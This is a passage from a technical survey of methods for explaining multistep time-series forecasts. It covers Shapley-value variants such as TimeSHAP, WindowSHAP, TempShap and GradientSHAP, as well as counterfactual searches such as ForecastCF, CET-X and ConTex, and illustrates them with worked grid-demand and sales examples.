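The attribution of 300 megawatts to yesterday's 6 p.m. temperature describes the effect of one input cell on one horizon step. The grid operator's forecaster has 192 input cells and 24 horizon steps, so each forecast involves 192 × 24 = 4,608 such effects. In general, there are $L \times D \times H$ effects. Inputs whose future values are known, such as holidays and planned promotions, add more. Nixtla's forecasting library NeuralForecast returns separate attributions for past values of the series, for past and future values of external variables, and for fixed properties of the series.

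Few people want to read thousands of attribution scores per forecast, so many tools reduce them to one score per input. A single score can hide large effects. In some forecasters, an input's effect changes from step to step even though the network applies the same rule at every step.

### Effects that cancel and effects that feed back

Suppose a promotion today raises a grocer's sales forecast for tomorrow by 2 crates and lowers the forecast for the day after by 2, because customers have already stocked up. The promotion's effect on the two-day total is zero, the same as for an input that the network ignores. That zero is correct, and it's enough for a grocer who orders once for both days, but it would badly mislead one who orders every morning. Averaging the sizes of the two effects instead gives 2 crates, but doesn't show which day's forecast rose and which fell.

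Averaging over many windows can also cancel opposite effects. A cold evening raises electricity demand in winter and may lower it in summer, when people turn off their air conditioning, so its average effect over a year can be small.

Recursive forecasters add another complication. Let $a$ be today's demand and $b$ yesterday's, and suppose the forecaster predicts each day as 0.5 times the latest value plus 0.3 times the one before:

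$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat{y}_1 &= 0.5a + 0.3b \\
\hat{y}_2 &= 0.5\hat{y}_1 + 0.3a = 0.55a + 0.15b \\
\hat{y}_3 &= 0.5\hat{y}_2 + 0.3\hat{y}_1 = 0.425a + 0.165b
\end{aligned}
$$

The weight of $a$ rises from 0.5 at the first step to 0.55 at the second, while the weight of $b$ falls from 0.3 to 0.15. Of the 0.55, 0.3 comes from $a$ directly and 0.25 comes through the first prediction. All of $b$'s effect on the second step also comes through the first prediction.

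Changing the observed window and rerunning the whole recursion gives the weights 0.55 and 0.15. Explaining only the second run of the network, with $\hat{y}_1$ treated as an ordinary input, gives a weight of 0.3 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, and the rest of the credit goes to $\hat{y}_1$, which is itself a prediction. Both results are correct, but only the first describes how the forecast depends on observed data.

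### Choosing what to explain

An attribution method needs a number to attribute, such as the forecast for one horizon step, the total over the day, the size of the peak or, once the outcome is known, the forecast's error. If the model predicts a distribution, the number could also be a quantile.

For example, suppose the prediction for 6 p.m. is a normal distribution with a mean of 9,000 megawatts and a standard deviation of 200. Its 90th percentile is about 9,256 megawatts. If one reading doubles the standard deviation to 400 without moving the mean, it raises the 90th percentile by about 256 megawatts. An operator deciding how much reserve power to keep ready would want to know about that reading.

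Raman, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2023), in *Why Did This Model Forecast This Future?*, try to explain a whole predicted distribution at once. Shapley and gradient methods explain a single number, so they summarise the distribution by its differential entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is. For a normal distribution over $d$ output values with covariance matrix $K$, this is

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2} \log\left[(2\pi e)^d \det K\right]$$

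The user picks a future period, such as when two pedestrians pass each other. The method then slides the observed window towards that period and calculates the entropy at each position. While the pedestrians walk straight at each other, either could step left or right, so the entropy is high. It drops when one of them commits to a side. The method scores each moment by how fast the entropy is changing, $S(t) = (dh/dt)^2$, so the moment when the pedestrian commits gets a high score.

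This procedure uses only real windows, so no one has to choose replacement values. But each slide adds a new observation, drops the oldest one and brings the window closer to the future period. The score doesn't separate these effects or identify the variable responsible.

The entropy also does not depend on the level of the forecast. Doubling the standard deviation raises the entropy by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but moving the whole distribution up by 1,000 megawatts leaves it unchanged. Raman, Hung and Loog (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, list this as an advantage. It helps in finding out when an outcome became predictable, but the method cannot explain why a forecast is high.

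To test the method, Raman and colleagues simulated conversations in which a listener's nod determines who speaks next. The method picked out frames 138 and 139, where the nod begins, when applied to a perfect forecaster, and also gave those frames higher scores when applied to a trained network. Four other attribution methods, applied to the predicted mean and standard deviation, did not pick them out, though Raman and colleagues call this comparison unfair because those methods were not built for distributions.

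Feedback also makes it harder to calculate the entropy of a forecast of many steps. A recursive probabilistic forecaster usually draws a random value from its prediction for step 1 and feeds it back to predict step 2. The joint entropy of the two steps is the entropy of step 1 plus the average entropy of step 2 over all possible values of step 1, but a single run covers only one of those values. Raman and colleagues suggest either adding up the entropies from one run as an approximation or estimating the joint entropy by sampling, which takes more computation.

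### The Shapley value

When the quantity to explain is a single number, the most common way to divide the credit among inputs that work together is the Shapley value. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it jointly. Here the players are inputs, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the number to explain when the forecaster receives the real values of the inputs in $S$ and replacement values for the rest. With a set $N$ of $n$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

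$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the payoff when $i$ is added to the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value of input $i$ is the average change in the payoff from revealing it, taken over all $n!$ orders.

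Suppose the operator has two thermometers, A and B, that usually agree. The 6 p.m. forecast is 8,700 megawatts with both readings replaced, 8,950 with either real reading restored, and 9,000 with both restored. There are only two orders for restoring the readings, and each thermometer adds 250 megawatts when it comes first and 50 when it comes second.

| Method | Credit to A (MW) | Credit to B (MW) | Sum (MW) |
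|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one reading from the full window | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Restore one reading to the blank window | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Shapley value | 150 | 150 | 300 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 300 megawatts that the readings contribute together. Shapley values always sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, a property called efficiency or local accuracy. Some other methods share this property. Alone, it is weak evidence that an explanation is right, since 290 and 10 also add up to 300. The Shapley method would not give that split because it gives equal credit to inputs that affect the payoff in the same way.

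Shapley values are also linear, so an input's value for the day's total is the sum of its values for the 24 hours. The grocer's promotion would still score zero on the two-day total. To avoid the cancellation, the analyst has to keep the steps separate, which requires no extra runs.

Exact Shapley values take so much computation mainly because the formula uses every coalition, or set of inputs. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ coalitions, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$ for the operator's 192 cells. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, runs the model on a random sample of coalitions and fits a linear model to the results, weighted so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Like other perturbation methods, KernelSHAP often runs the model on unrealistic inputs.

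### Making the calculation affordable

Using fewer players can reduce the computation. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) adapted KernelSHAP to recurrent networks by replacing values throughout the sequence, not just in the latest row. The players can be whole variables, whole time steps or individual cells. They used it to explain a gated recurrent network for detecting bank accounts taken over by fraudsters. The network is a classifier, and some of its input histories contain more than 2,000 logins, transactions and changes of settings.

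Their method shortens these histories before scoring them. Starting from the newest event, it moves a dividing line back one event at a time. At each position, it treats everything before the line as one player and everything after it as another, so computing exact Shapley values requires only four coalitions. When the older part's score falls below a threshold, the method stops and keeps that part as a single player.

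A threshold of 0.025 reduced the median history from 138.5 events to 14. Bento and colleagues could then calculate exact values for 58 percent of the histories with a budget of 32,000 coalitions, up from 10 percent. The standard deviation of the estimates over repeated runs also fell from 1.71 times their mean to 0.98 times, which is still a large spread.

To score individual cells, the method first finds the variables and time steps with high scores. It keeps the cells where these intersect separate and groups the rest. In the paper's illustration, a history of 60 events and 10 variables has 600 cells, but two important events and three important variables leave only 13 players.

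In the explanations, the latest event accounted for an average of 41 percent of the fraud score, so an explainer limited to the current event would have missed more than half of the score. The client's age also received an unexpectedly high attribution, and a later audit found that the network raised more false alarms about older clients.

The shortening step assumes that a block with a small total contains nothing important. But if one old event raises the score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, the block will look negligible. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2023) also disputes the assumption that the oldest time steps matter least. That assumption often fails in forecasting. For example, demand at the same hour last week may be the oldest reading in the window and one of the most informative. A reading may also matter little for the next hour but a lot for the same hour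 tomorrow, so a cut that is safe for one horizon step may be unsafe for another.

WindowSHAP, by Nayebi and colleagues, instead groups neighbouring time steps. If the grid operator splits the 96 hours of each of its two variables into eight blocks of 12, there are 16 players and 65,536 coalitions, few enough to run them all. The simplest version of WindowSHAP uses fixed blocks like these. A second version slides an overlapping block along the sequence and averages the results. A third starts with one block per variable and keeps halving any block whose score exceeds a threshold. The models tested were again classifiers. On hospital data with 120 hourly steps, merging every ten steps cut computing time by 80 percent compared with KernelSHAP.

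WindowSHAP with fixed blocks scores each hour by dividing its block's score equally among the block's hours. This keeps the total correct but doesn't show which hour mattered. The halving version can split a block to get finer scores, but it leaves the block whole if large positive and negative effects inside it cancel out.

The other way to reduce the computation is to explain a simpler model. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) collects a forecaster's predictions for many past dates and trains a surrogate, an ensemble of decision trees, to reproduce them. The surrogate's inputs are quantities a person can understand, such as sales a year ago, the highest sales in the last three days, the day of the week or whether it is a holiday. A fast algorithm called TreeSHAP then calculates Shapley values for the trees. Users can get explanations for one step of the horizon, a stretch of it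 or the forecaster as a whole.

Raykar and colleagues tested this on five datasets and six forecasters, none of them a neural network. Several forecasters were simple enough to check whether an explanation was right. For one that repeats the value from 52 weeks earlier, the method correctly identified that value as the main input. The surrogate matched the forecasters less closely as they became more complex, but it also matched some simple ones poorly. On daily sales of jeans, its predictions differed from those of an exponentially weighted average by 16 percent.

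They also perturbed the series and checked whether changes in the forecast correlated with changes in the sum of the scores. The highest average correlation for any forecaster was about 0.65 for single horizon steps and 0.24 for whole-forecaster explanations. But Shapley values add up to the surrogate's prediction minus a baseline, so this check mainly tests how well the surrogate follows the forecaster and doesn't test whether the scores credit the right features.

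The surrogate is recursive, so at step 10 the feature "sales on the previous day" is the surrogate's ninth prediction. The credit assigned to that feature doesn't show which observations the ninth prediction was based on. If the original forecaster predicts all its steps at once, it has no such feature.

*Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) applies a similar approach to AutoGluon, a system that combines several forecasters. It gives the surrogate only a few past values so that the credit isn't spread thinly over many of them. An optional adjustment makes the scores add up to AutoGluon's own forecast, but it can't give credit to a past value that the surrogate never received.

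### Scoring every cell at every step

TempShap, the method of Zhao and colleagues, keeps every input cell and every horizon step separate. In their Jena climate data, 24 hours of 14 weather variables make 336 players. With 24 horizon steps, that gives 8,064 scores per window. The payoff at horizon step $\tau$ is the negative squared error of the forecast:

$$v_\tau(S) = -\big(y_\tau - F(X|_S)_\tau\big)^2$$

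Here $y_\tau$ is the actual outcome, and $X|_S$ is the window with every cell outside $S$ set to its variable's training mean. A cell's score is positive if the cell made the forecast more accurate and negative if it made the forecast less accurate.

TempShap therefore explains a forecast's error after the fact, not the forecast. Suppose last night's cold raised the operator's forecast from 8,800 to 9,000 megawatts. With the same network, window and forecast, the credit TempShap gives the cold reading depends on actual demand. If demand is 9,100, the squared error falls from 90,000 to 10,000 and the credit is positive. If demand is 8,800, the squared error rises from zero to 40,000 and the credit is negative.

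The timing of the influence depends much less on this choice. When Zhao and colleagues attributed the prediction instead of the error, the average centre of influence within the input window moved by no more than 0.3 steps in any of nine combinations of dataset and network, and the top-ranked variable changed in only one.

There are too many coalitions ($2^{336}$) to evaluate, so TempShap samples orders in which to restore the cells. It starts with every cell replaced, restores the cells one at a time in random order, and records how each restoration changes the error at every horizon step. It then repeats the process in the reverse order. One pass through the Jena cells takes 337 model runs and gives a contribution for every cell at every step. The usual 32 pairs of passes take 21,568 runs per window.

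Reversing each order removes much of the sampling noise. To see why, take a linear forecaster, where restoring cell $c$ always changes the forecast by the same amount, $q_c$. If $e_0$ is the error with everything replaced, then

$$v(S) = -\Big(e_0 - \sum_{c \in S} q_c\Big)^2$$

For a linear forecaster, expanding the square gives terms that involve either one cell or two. A two-cell term goes to whichever cell comes second in the order. Each cell comes second once across an order and its reverse, so the two cells share the term equally, as the Shapley value requires. A single pair of passes therefore gives exact Shapley values. In a nonlinear network, only terms that involve three or more cells can add noise.

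The relative error for the Jena LSTM was 0.22 with one pair of passes and 0.60 with two independent orders. Pairing did not help a transformer trained on exchange rates, whose error was 1.75 with one pair and 1.64 with two independent orders. With 32 pairs, the transformer's error was still 0.36, so its individual cell scores are unreliable.

Zhao and colleagues tested TempShap on artificial data where they knew the answer. In one dataset, one variable mattered only at steps 8 to 11 of the window and another only at steps 16 to 19. The true centres of these ranges were 9.5 and 17.5, and TempShap's estimates for a trained LSTM were 9.7 and 17.0. In another dataset, the signal shrank by 15 percent with each horizon step, and the scores shrank with it. TempShap also closely matched an exact calculation in a game with only 12 cells.

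Coarse players made the estimated centres less accurate on the task also given to *PAX-TS*, where the true centres were 9 and 17. TempShap put them at 9.4 and 16.4. *GroupSegment-SHAP*, whose players are groups of variables over segments of time, put them at 13.0 and 11.5, which reverses their order.

### Inputs that carry the same information

The two-thermometer problem is the main reason to pay for Shapley values. In the artificial task with two noisy copies of one signal, Zhao and colleagues measured the pair's joint value as the rise in error when both copies were missing. They then compared the credit that each method gave to the pair:

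| Correlation between the two inputs | Removing one at a time | TempShap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 104% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 109% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 72% |

At a correlation of 0.20, the two methods' results vary so much between training runs that the difference between them means little.

TempShap's figures can exceed 100 percent because efficiency fixes only the total over all players, not the share of any particular pair. When Zhao and colleagues made whole variables the players instead of cells, the exact Shapley values for the same kind of pair totaled about 347 percent of its joint value and were split unevenly between the copies. This is partly because removing the entire history of one copy while keeping the other creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. The Shapley value of an input therefore depends on the choice of players as well as on the payoff and the replacement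 values.

### How importance changes along the horizon

TempShap also measures how many horizon steps it takes for the ranking of the variables to settle. At each step, it ranks the variables by the total size of their scores so far and compares this ranking with the one for the full horizon. The ranking has settled once the rank correlation reaches 0.9 and stays at or above 0.9. With 14 variables, at most four of the 91 pairs are then in a different order.

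The ranking for the Jena LSTM became stable at step 16 of 24, compared with step 17 for a transformer on the same data and step 2 for a linear model. The LSTM trained on exchange rates had a stable ranking from the first step. A user who looked only at the first few hours of the Jena forecast would therefore get a different ranking from one who looked at the whole day. These results come from one trained network of each kind, so they may not hold for every LSTM.

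The ranking of variables can stay stable while their effects change. Zhao and colleagues built a dataset in which the effects of four variables all faded along the horizon but kept the same order. The ranking settled immediately, although the scores kept shrinking.

### Whether the extra cost pays off

Zhao and colleagues tested the rankings by deletion, replacing a tenth of the cells at a time and scoring how early the forecasts got worse. They trained each of nine combinations of dataset and network three times, for 27 runs. When they replaced deleted cells with the training mean, TempShap's ranking scored better than the ranking from removing one cell at a time in 26 of the 27 runs. The difference was large for the Jena LSTM (1.12 versus 0.63) but negligible on the electrical-transformer data, where a single variable dominates.

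The signs of the scores account for much of this advantage. TempShap ranks the cells that reduce the error first, so the test replaces those first and leaves the network with the cells that increase it. Partway through the test, the forecasts for some datasets were worse than when every cell had been replaced. When Zhao and colleagues ignored the signs and ranked the same cells by the size of their scores, TempShap beat the one-at-a-time method in only 16 runs.

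As in the comparison with *PAX-TS*, the advantage disappeared when the deleted cells were replaced with values predicted from the remaining ones. TempShap then beat one-at-a-time removal in only 11 of the 27 runs, and the ranking that ignored signs had the highest median score. The predicted values were poor for some of the electrical-transformer data, but even without that dataset, TempShap won only 5 of the remaining 18 runs. The original result therefore shows that TempShap identifies which cells matter when they are replaced with the mean, as they were when its scores were calculated, but not that its ranking is better in general.

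### A day-ahead wind-power forecast

In *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, Southam, Fan and Li (2026) attributed a realistic recurrent network's full 24-hour forecast to its inputs. They used records for simulated sites in Washington, New York, Iowa and Texas from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's WIND dataset. The network was an LSTM encoder-decoder with attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder weight the input hours differently for each prediction. It received 48 hours of power output, weather and calendar variables, and a code for the site.

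GradientSHAP uses derivatives instead of removing inputs. For cell $c$ and horizon step $\tau$, it calculates

$$\phi_{c,\tau} = \mathbb{E}_{X',\,\alpha}\left[(x_c - x'_c)\,\frac{\partial F_\tau\big(X' + \alpha(X - X')\big)}{\partial x_c}\right]$$

The method draws a background window $X'$ from the data and picks a random point on the straight line between it and the real window $X$. For each input cell, it multiplies the derivative at that point by the difference between the cell's values in $X$ and $X'$, then averages over many draws. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one horizon step with respect to every input cell, so this takes much less computation than running thousands of coalitions. Southam and colleagues used 5,000 background windows and explained 300 forecasts.

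The scores are related to Shapley values but not always equal to them. For a network that computes $x_1^2 x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1 and a background of zeros, the Shapley value gives each input half the credit, but averaging the derivatives along the line gives two-thirds to $x_1$ and one-third to $x_2$. They differ because moving along the line changes both inputs together, whereas the Shapley calculation changes them one at a time.

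Power output and the site code had the highest scores overall, but at different parts of the horizon. The score for power came almost entirely from the latest hour and was substantial only for the first seven prediction steps. After that the site code dominated, especially in the middle of the forecast. A single ranking for the whole day would show that both inputs were important but hide this change. The pattern is plausible because a wind farm's current output is less useful for predicting its output many hours ahead, so the network then has to rely more on what is typical for the site.

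The site code's score needs some caution because its size depends partly on a workaround. The network receives the site as an integer, which has no useful derivative, and the standard software gave it no credit. Southam and colleagues instead added up the derivatives of the nine numbers that the network uses to represent each site. They judged the explanations mainly by their fit with the known physics of wind power, not by deleting inputs and checking the forecasts, and they acknowledge that unrealistic samples may have biased the scores.

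To compare individual sites, Southam and colleagues added each site's signed scores over all 24 horizon steps. Sites in Washington and Texas scored highest, and some in New York and Iowa scored low. A site that raises the forecast overnight and lowers it by the same amount in the afternoon would score zero.

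## Searching for an input that would change the forecast

A counterfactual search reverses the order of attribution: the user specifies the forecast, and the search looks for an input. The grid operator whose forecaster predicts 9,000 megawatts for tomorrow evening might set a target band of 5,000 to 8,500 megawatts for every hour. If $\ell_\tau$ and $u_\tau$ are the lower and upper limits at horizon step $\tau$, the task is to find the changed window $X'$ that solves

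$$\min_{X'} \; \mathrm{dist}(X, X') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_\tau \le F(X')_\tau \le u_\tau \quad \text{for } \tau = 1, \dots, H$$

The changed window should also be realistic, and it has to stay close to the real window because a distant one explains little. Replacing four days in January with four days in May would probably lower the forecast, but it wouldn't show the operator which part of the January weather mattered.

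Researchers usually report three measures of success. The validity ratio is the share of horizon steps at which the new forecast falls inside the band, averaged over many windows. Proximity is the distance between the changed window and the original, so lower is better. Compactness is the share of input cells that change by no more than a small tolerance.

A validity ratio of 0.75 can mean that three-quarters of the searches succeeded completely, or that every search left a quarter of the horizon outside the band. The second result would not meet the operator's goal, because the forecast would still be above 8,500 megawatts for six hours.

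### Many inputs give the same forecast

Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's value as the average of the last two values, both of which are 10. To get a forecast of 12, we can add 2 to each value, add 4 to only one, or add 104 to one and subtract 100 from the other. All three changes give 12, so we can't choose between them using the forecaster alone.

The distance measure determines which answer the search returns. The Euclidean distance is 2.83 for changing both values and 4 for changing one, so a search that minimises it changes both, while a search that minimises the number of changed cells changes only one. The sum of the absolute changes is 4 in either case, so a search that minimises this sum could return either answer, or any other split of the change between the two values.

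When the weights differ, the measures disagree in more ways. The earlier temperature forecaster gives today's reading a weight of 0.6 and yesterday's a weight of 0.4. These are the smallest changes that raise its forecast by 2 degrees, according to three measures:

| Quantity to minimise | Change to today's reading | Change to yesterday's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | +2.31 | +1.54 |
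| Sum of absolute changes | +3.33 | 0 |
| Largest single change | +2.00 | +2.00 |

In the middle row, yesterday's reading stays the same although the forecaster uses it. A cell may therefore be important even if a counterfactual input doesn't change it.

The units of the inputs also affect which counterfactual a search returns. *CERTIFAI* (2019), which searches for counterfactual inputs to classifiers, describes a person whom a model rates at high risk of diabetes. Lowering the person's glucose by 34 would change the prediction, and so would lowering their body mass index to 10.1. Nobody could safely reach that index, but the search returned it because the change was numerically smaller. It stopped doing so when the researchers restricted the allowed values.

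Different answers can point in opposite directions. *Counterfactual Explanations with Domain Knowledge in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) lists four changed versions of a patient's step counts, each of which moves the patient's glucose from the prediabetic range to the normal one. The real record totals 858 steps. Two of the changed records total 1,641 and 1,528 steps, which suggests walking almost twice as much, while the other two total 743 and 679, which suggests walking less. The 679-step record is the closest to the real one in Euclidean distance, so the result of a search that returned only the nearest answer would have suggested walking less.

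### Following the gradient into the band

The method of Wang and colleagues, ForecastCF, changes the input window by gradient descent. It first needs a target band. In their experiments, the band starts around the median $c$ of the real window, with a width that depends on the window's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\ell_1 = c\,(1 + s - r\sigma), \qquad u_1 = c\,(1 + s + r\sigma)$$

The user chooses the shift $s$ and the width factor $r$. On data rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a window with a median of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a band from 0.45 to 0.55 if $s = 0$ and $r = 1$. The band then rises or falls by a percentage the user sets, following a straight line or a curve to the end of the horizon. Users can also cap the limits. Wang and colleagues suggest capping them for blood pressure, where a clinician may want a patient's forecast to rise and then stay level.

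The loss measures how far the forecast is from both limits, but only at the horizon steps outside the band. With squared distances, as in the paper's gradient, it is

$$L = \sum_{\tau=1}^{H} v_\tau \left[\big(F(X')_\tau - \ell_\tau\big)^2 + \big(F(X')_\tau - u_\tau\big)^2\right], \qquad v_\tau = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell_\tau \le F(X')_\tau \le u_\tau \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

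The sum of the two squares is smallest halfway between the limits, so minimising it moves forecast steps outside the band towards the middle. Once a step enters the band, its $v_\tau$ becomes zero and the step no longer influences the search. If it drifts out again while the search corrects other steps, as it may, its $v_\tau$ returns to 1.

The search begins with $X'$ equal to the real window. It runs the forecaster, calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to each input cell and moves each cell slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then runs the forecaster again and updates the $v_\tau$. The search stops when the whole forecast is inside the band or after 100 updates, so the window it returns may still produce a forecast that is partly outside the band. The search needs the forecaster's derivatives, even though Wang and colleagues call the forecaster a black box.

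For the forecaster that averages two values, both initially 10, and a target band from 11.5 to 12.5, the search raises both values equally because the forecast has the same derivative with respect to each. It stops when each value reaches about 11.5, where the forecast just enters the band.

Neither this loss nor the paper's formal statement of the problem includes the distance between $X'$ and $X$. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual loss for counterfactual explanations does include it. In ForecastCF, the changed window stays close to the real one only because the search starts there, takes small steps and stops early. If an early update changes a cell that later turns out not to matter, no term in the loss moves it back.

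The optimiser, the rule that turns derivatives into steps, therefore affects which answer the search finds. ForecastCF uses Adam, which divides each cell's step by the recent size of its derivatives, so cells with large and small weights move by similar amounts at first, as in the bottom row of the temperature table. Plain gradient descent would move them in proportion to their weights, as in the top row.

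Wang and colleagues tested four forecasters: a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent encoder-decoder (Seq2seq), a version of WaveNet with dilated convolutions, and N-BEATS, which consists of fully connected layers. The six datasets range from daily withdrawals at cash machines to the blood pressure of intensive-care patients. These are the validity ratios:

| Forecaster | Bank data (CIF2016) | Cash withdrawals (NN5) | Tourism | Finance (M4) | Share prices (SP500) | Blood pressure (MIMIC) |
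|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.781 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.832 | 0.688 | 0.941 |
| Seq2seq | 0.792 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.833 | 0.557 | 0.912 |
| WaveNet | 0.742 | 0.997 | 0.958 | 0.867 | 0.933 | 0.887 |
| N-BEATS | 0.699 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.884 | 0.879 | 0.928 |

ForecastCF had a higher ratio than two simple alternatives in all 24 cases. One alternative multiplies the whole window by the desired percentage change. The other uses a training series close to the middle of the band as the counterfactual input.

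Some of these targets were very easy to reach. For Seq2seq on cash withdrawals, the average distance from the real window was only 0.012, and 98 percent of the input cells stayed the same. Most of the forecasts must have been inside their bands already, or very close to them, so the ratio of 0.995 there is little evidence of how well the search works.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the forecast stays inside the band without a break. Wang and colleagues therefore report a second score, which measures how far along the horizon the forecast gets from the first step before it leaves the band. For the GRU on share prices this score was 0.338, about half the validity ratio, so the typical counterfactual forecast left the band well before the end of its 60 days.

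In separate tests on the bank data, validity fell as the requested percentage change grew and rose as the band widened. A user can therefore raise validity by requesting a smaller change or a wider band.

The running time depends heavily on the forecaster. Explaining 50 windows of bank data took 54 seconds for the GRU, 157 for N-BEATS, 163 for Seq2seq and 987 for WaveNet. This is about one second per explanation for the GRU and 20 for WaveNet.

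### Changing only the external variables

ForecastCF changes the past values of the series it forecasts. For a shop, this means changing past sales, which the shop can't set directly. *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (Kinjo, 2025) introduces CET-X, which instead changes external variables such as advertising. CET-X also restricts the changes to the latest $q$ time steps. Kinjo argues that a company can learn more from changes to its last three months of advertising than from changes to its last ten years.

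If $x$ is the series to forecast and $z_k$ are the external variables, CET-X looks for new values $\tilde z_{k,t}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t=T-q}^{T} w_t\,(\bar x_t - \hat x_t)^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{k} \sum_{t=T-q}^{T-1} \delta_{k,t}\,(\tilde z_{k,t} - z_{k,t})^2$$

Here $\bar x_t$ is the target and $\hat x_t$ is the forecast with the new values, which the forecaster produces recursively. The weights $w_t$ determine which steps have to be near the target. The other term penalises distance from the real values, and $\delta_{k,t}$ can give some changes a larger penalty than others. Users can exclude variables that nobody controls, such as the weather.

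The last target step, $T$, is the present. CET-X is therefore meant to explain how sales could have reached a target by now, not how next month's sales could reach it. Kinjo chose this setup because the aim is to investigate past causes and because future external values don't exist yet, so there are no starting values from which to measure distance. Users who want to explain a real forecast could start from the latest values, a recent average or predicted values.

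The penalty can also remove the ambiguity among answers. With the average of two values at 10, a target of 12 and all weights equal to 1, the method minimises

$$\left(12 - \frac{20 + d_1 + d_2}{2}\right)^2 + \lambda\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2)$$

The solution is $d_1 = d_2 = 2/(1 + 2\lambda)$, which is unique for any positive $\lambda$ but one of infinitely many when $\lambda = 0$. A positive $\lambda$ also makes the forecast miss the target. The forecast is 11.67 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 10.67 for $\lambda = 1$.

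The answer is unique if the whole expression is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. The squared penalty guarantees this for a linear forecaster, and Kinjo derives an exact formula for the answer in that case. A large enough $\lambda$ can have the same effect for some nonlinear forecasters. Kinjo acknowledges that uniqueness is generally hard to guarantee for networks such as LSTMs, where the search may stop at one of several local minima.

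Kinjo first tested the method on simulated data in which each value was 0.6 times the previous one, plus 0.2 times one external variable, 0.5 times another and some noise. To move the series towards a target of 2, the search changed the stronger variable by an average of 1.72 at the latest step, 1.00 one step earlier and 0.58 one step before that. The changes to the weaker variable were 0.72, 0.42 and 0.24. A squared penalty should produce this pattern because it makes the change to each input proportional to that input's effect, and in this simulation the effect of an external variable shrinks by a factor of 0.6 with each step into the past.

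In a nonlinear simulation where an LSTM was the most accurate forecaster, the external variables affected the series mainly through their squares, so both positive and negative values could raise it. The average change to every variable was close to zero, which could wrongly suggest that none of them mattered. The standard deviation of the changes was more informative, at about 0.84 for the stronger variable and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the weaker one.

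The real-data example uses 61 months of Google searches in Japan. A GRU predicted searches for sake from their own past and from searches for *washoku* (Japanese cuisine) and *nabe* (hot pot). To raise the prediction, CET-X increased searches for Japanese cuisine steadily over four months and searches for hot pot mainly in the latest month. Kinjo interprets this as a marketing strategy in which making Japanese cuisine more available increases sake sales gradually, while hot pot increases them quickly.

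The data don't support that reading, because they contain neither availability nor sales. Searches for sake and hot pot follow a similar seasonal pattern, so the GRU could have learned that both rise at the same time of year.

### Training one network to propose the changes

ForecastCF and CET-X start a new search for every window. Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026), in *ConTex*, train a single network that takes any window and target and immediately proposes the changes. The network, $G$, receives the window, its current forecast and a short description $c$ of the target. It returns a mask $m$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each cell, and a signed strength $s$:

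$$(m, s) = G(X, F(X), c), \qquad X' = X + m \odot s$$

The mask shows where to change the window, and the strength shows by how much and in which direction. The forecaster stays fixed while $G$ trains on many windows and targets.

The training loss has four parts. Two of them use the forecast's distance from the middle of the band, $\mu_\tau$, divided by half the band's width, $w_\tau$:

$$\delta_\tau = \frac{F(X')_\tau - \mu_\tau}{w_\tau}$$

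If the band runs from 8,000 to 8,500 megawatts, a forecast of 8,500 gives $\delta_\tau = 1$ and a forecast of 8,750 gives $\delta_\tau = 2$. The loss has four parts. The first is the average size of $\delta_\tau$, and the second is a smoothed count of the steps where its size exceeds 1. The third is the average absolute change to the input, which is the closeness term that ForecastCF lacks. The fourth lowers the loss for masks that concentrate on a few cells and have entries near 0 or 1.

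Voets and colleagues tested ConTex on four datasets with four non-recurrent forecasters: the transformer PatchTST and the networks N-HiTS, DLinear and TiDE. ConTex had a higher validity ratio than ForecastCF in all 16 combinations of dataset and forecaster, and left more cells unchanged in 14. But its counterfactuals were farther from the real window on average in all 16, despite the closeness term. For N-HiTS on cash withdrawals, ConTex had a validity ratio of 0.971 and an average distance of 16.0, compared with 0.519 and 4.1 for ForecastCF.

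Voets and colleagues argue that a small distance means little when the changed window misses its target. The objection is fair, because a search that changes nothing has a perfect distance score. However, their own results suggest that much of the gap between ConTex and ForecastCF reflects a choice about how to balance staying close to the original window against reaching the target. When they trained ConTex with more weight on closeness and a squared penalty, its distance fell to 5.9 and its validity ratio to 0.603, both much nearer to ForecastCF's. This version also changed 93 percent of the cells.

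ConTex's main practical advantage is speed. It needs about 0.007 seconds per explanation, while ForecastCF, with the same forecaster and data, averaged 32 seconds for a flat target at the median and 108 seconds for one at the 95th percentile. Training ConTex took 51 minutes, so it begins to save time after about 95 explanations if each search takes 32 seconds. Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues also replaced separate searches with a trained network, but for classifiers. Their network was also fast, and it changed the series more in total than methods that alter only part of it.

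A shared network treats similar windows consistently, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest change for any of them. Voets and colleagues also present the mask as a kind of attribution that shows which time steps to change. The mask depends on the training penalties as well as the forecaster, so a cell with a mask value near zero may still matter to the forecast. In the temperature example, a penalty on the number of changes would give yesterday's reading a mask value of zero.

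### How the choice of target affects the scores

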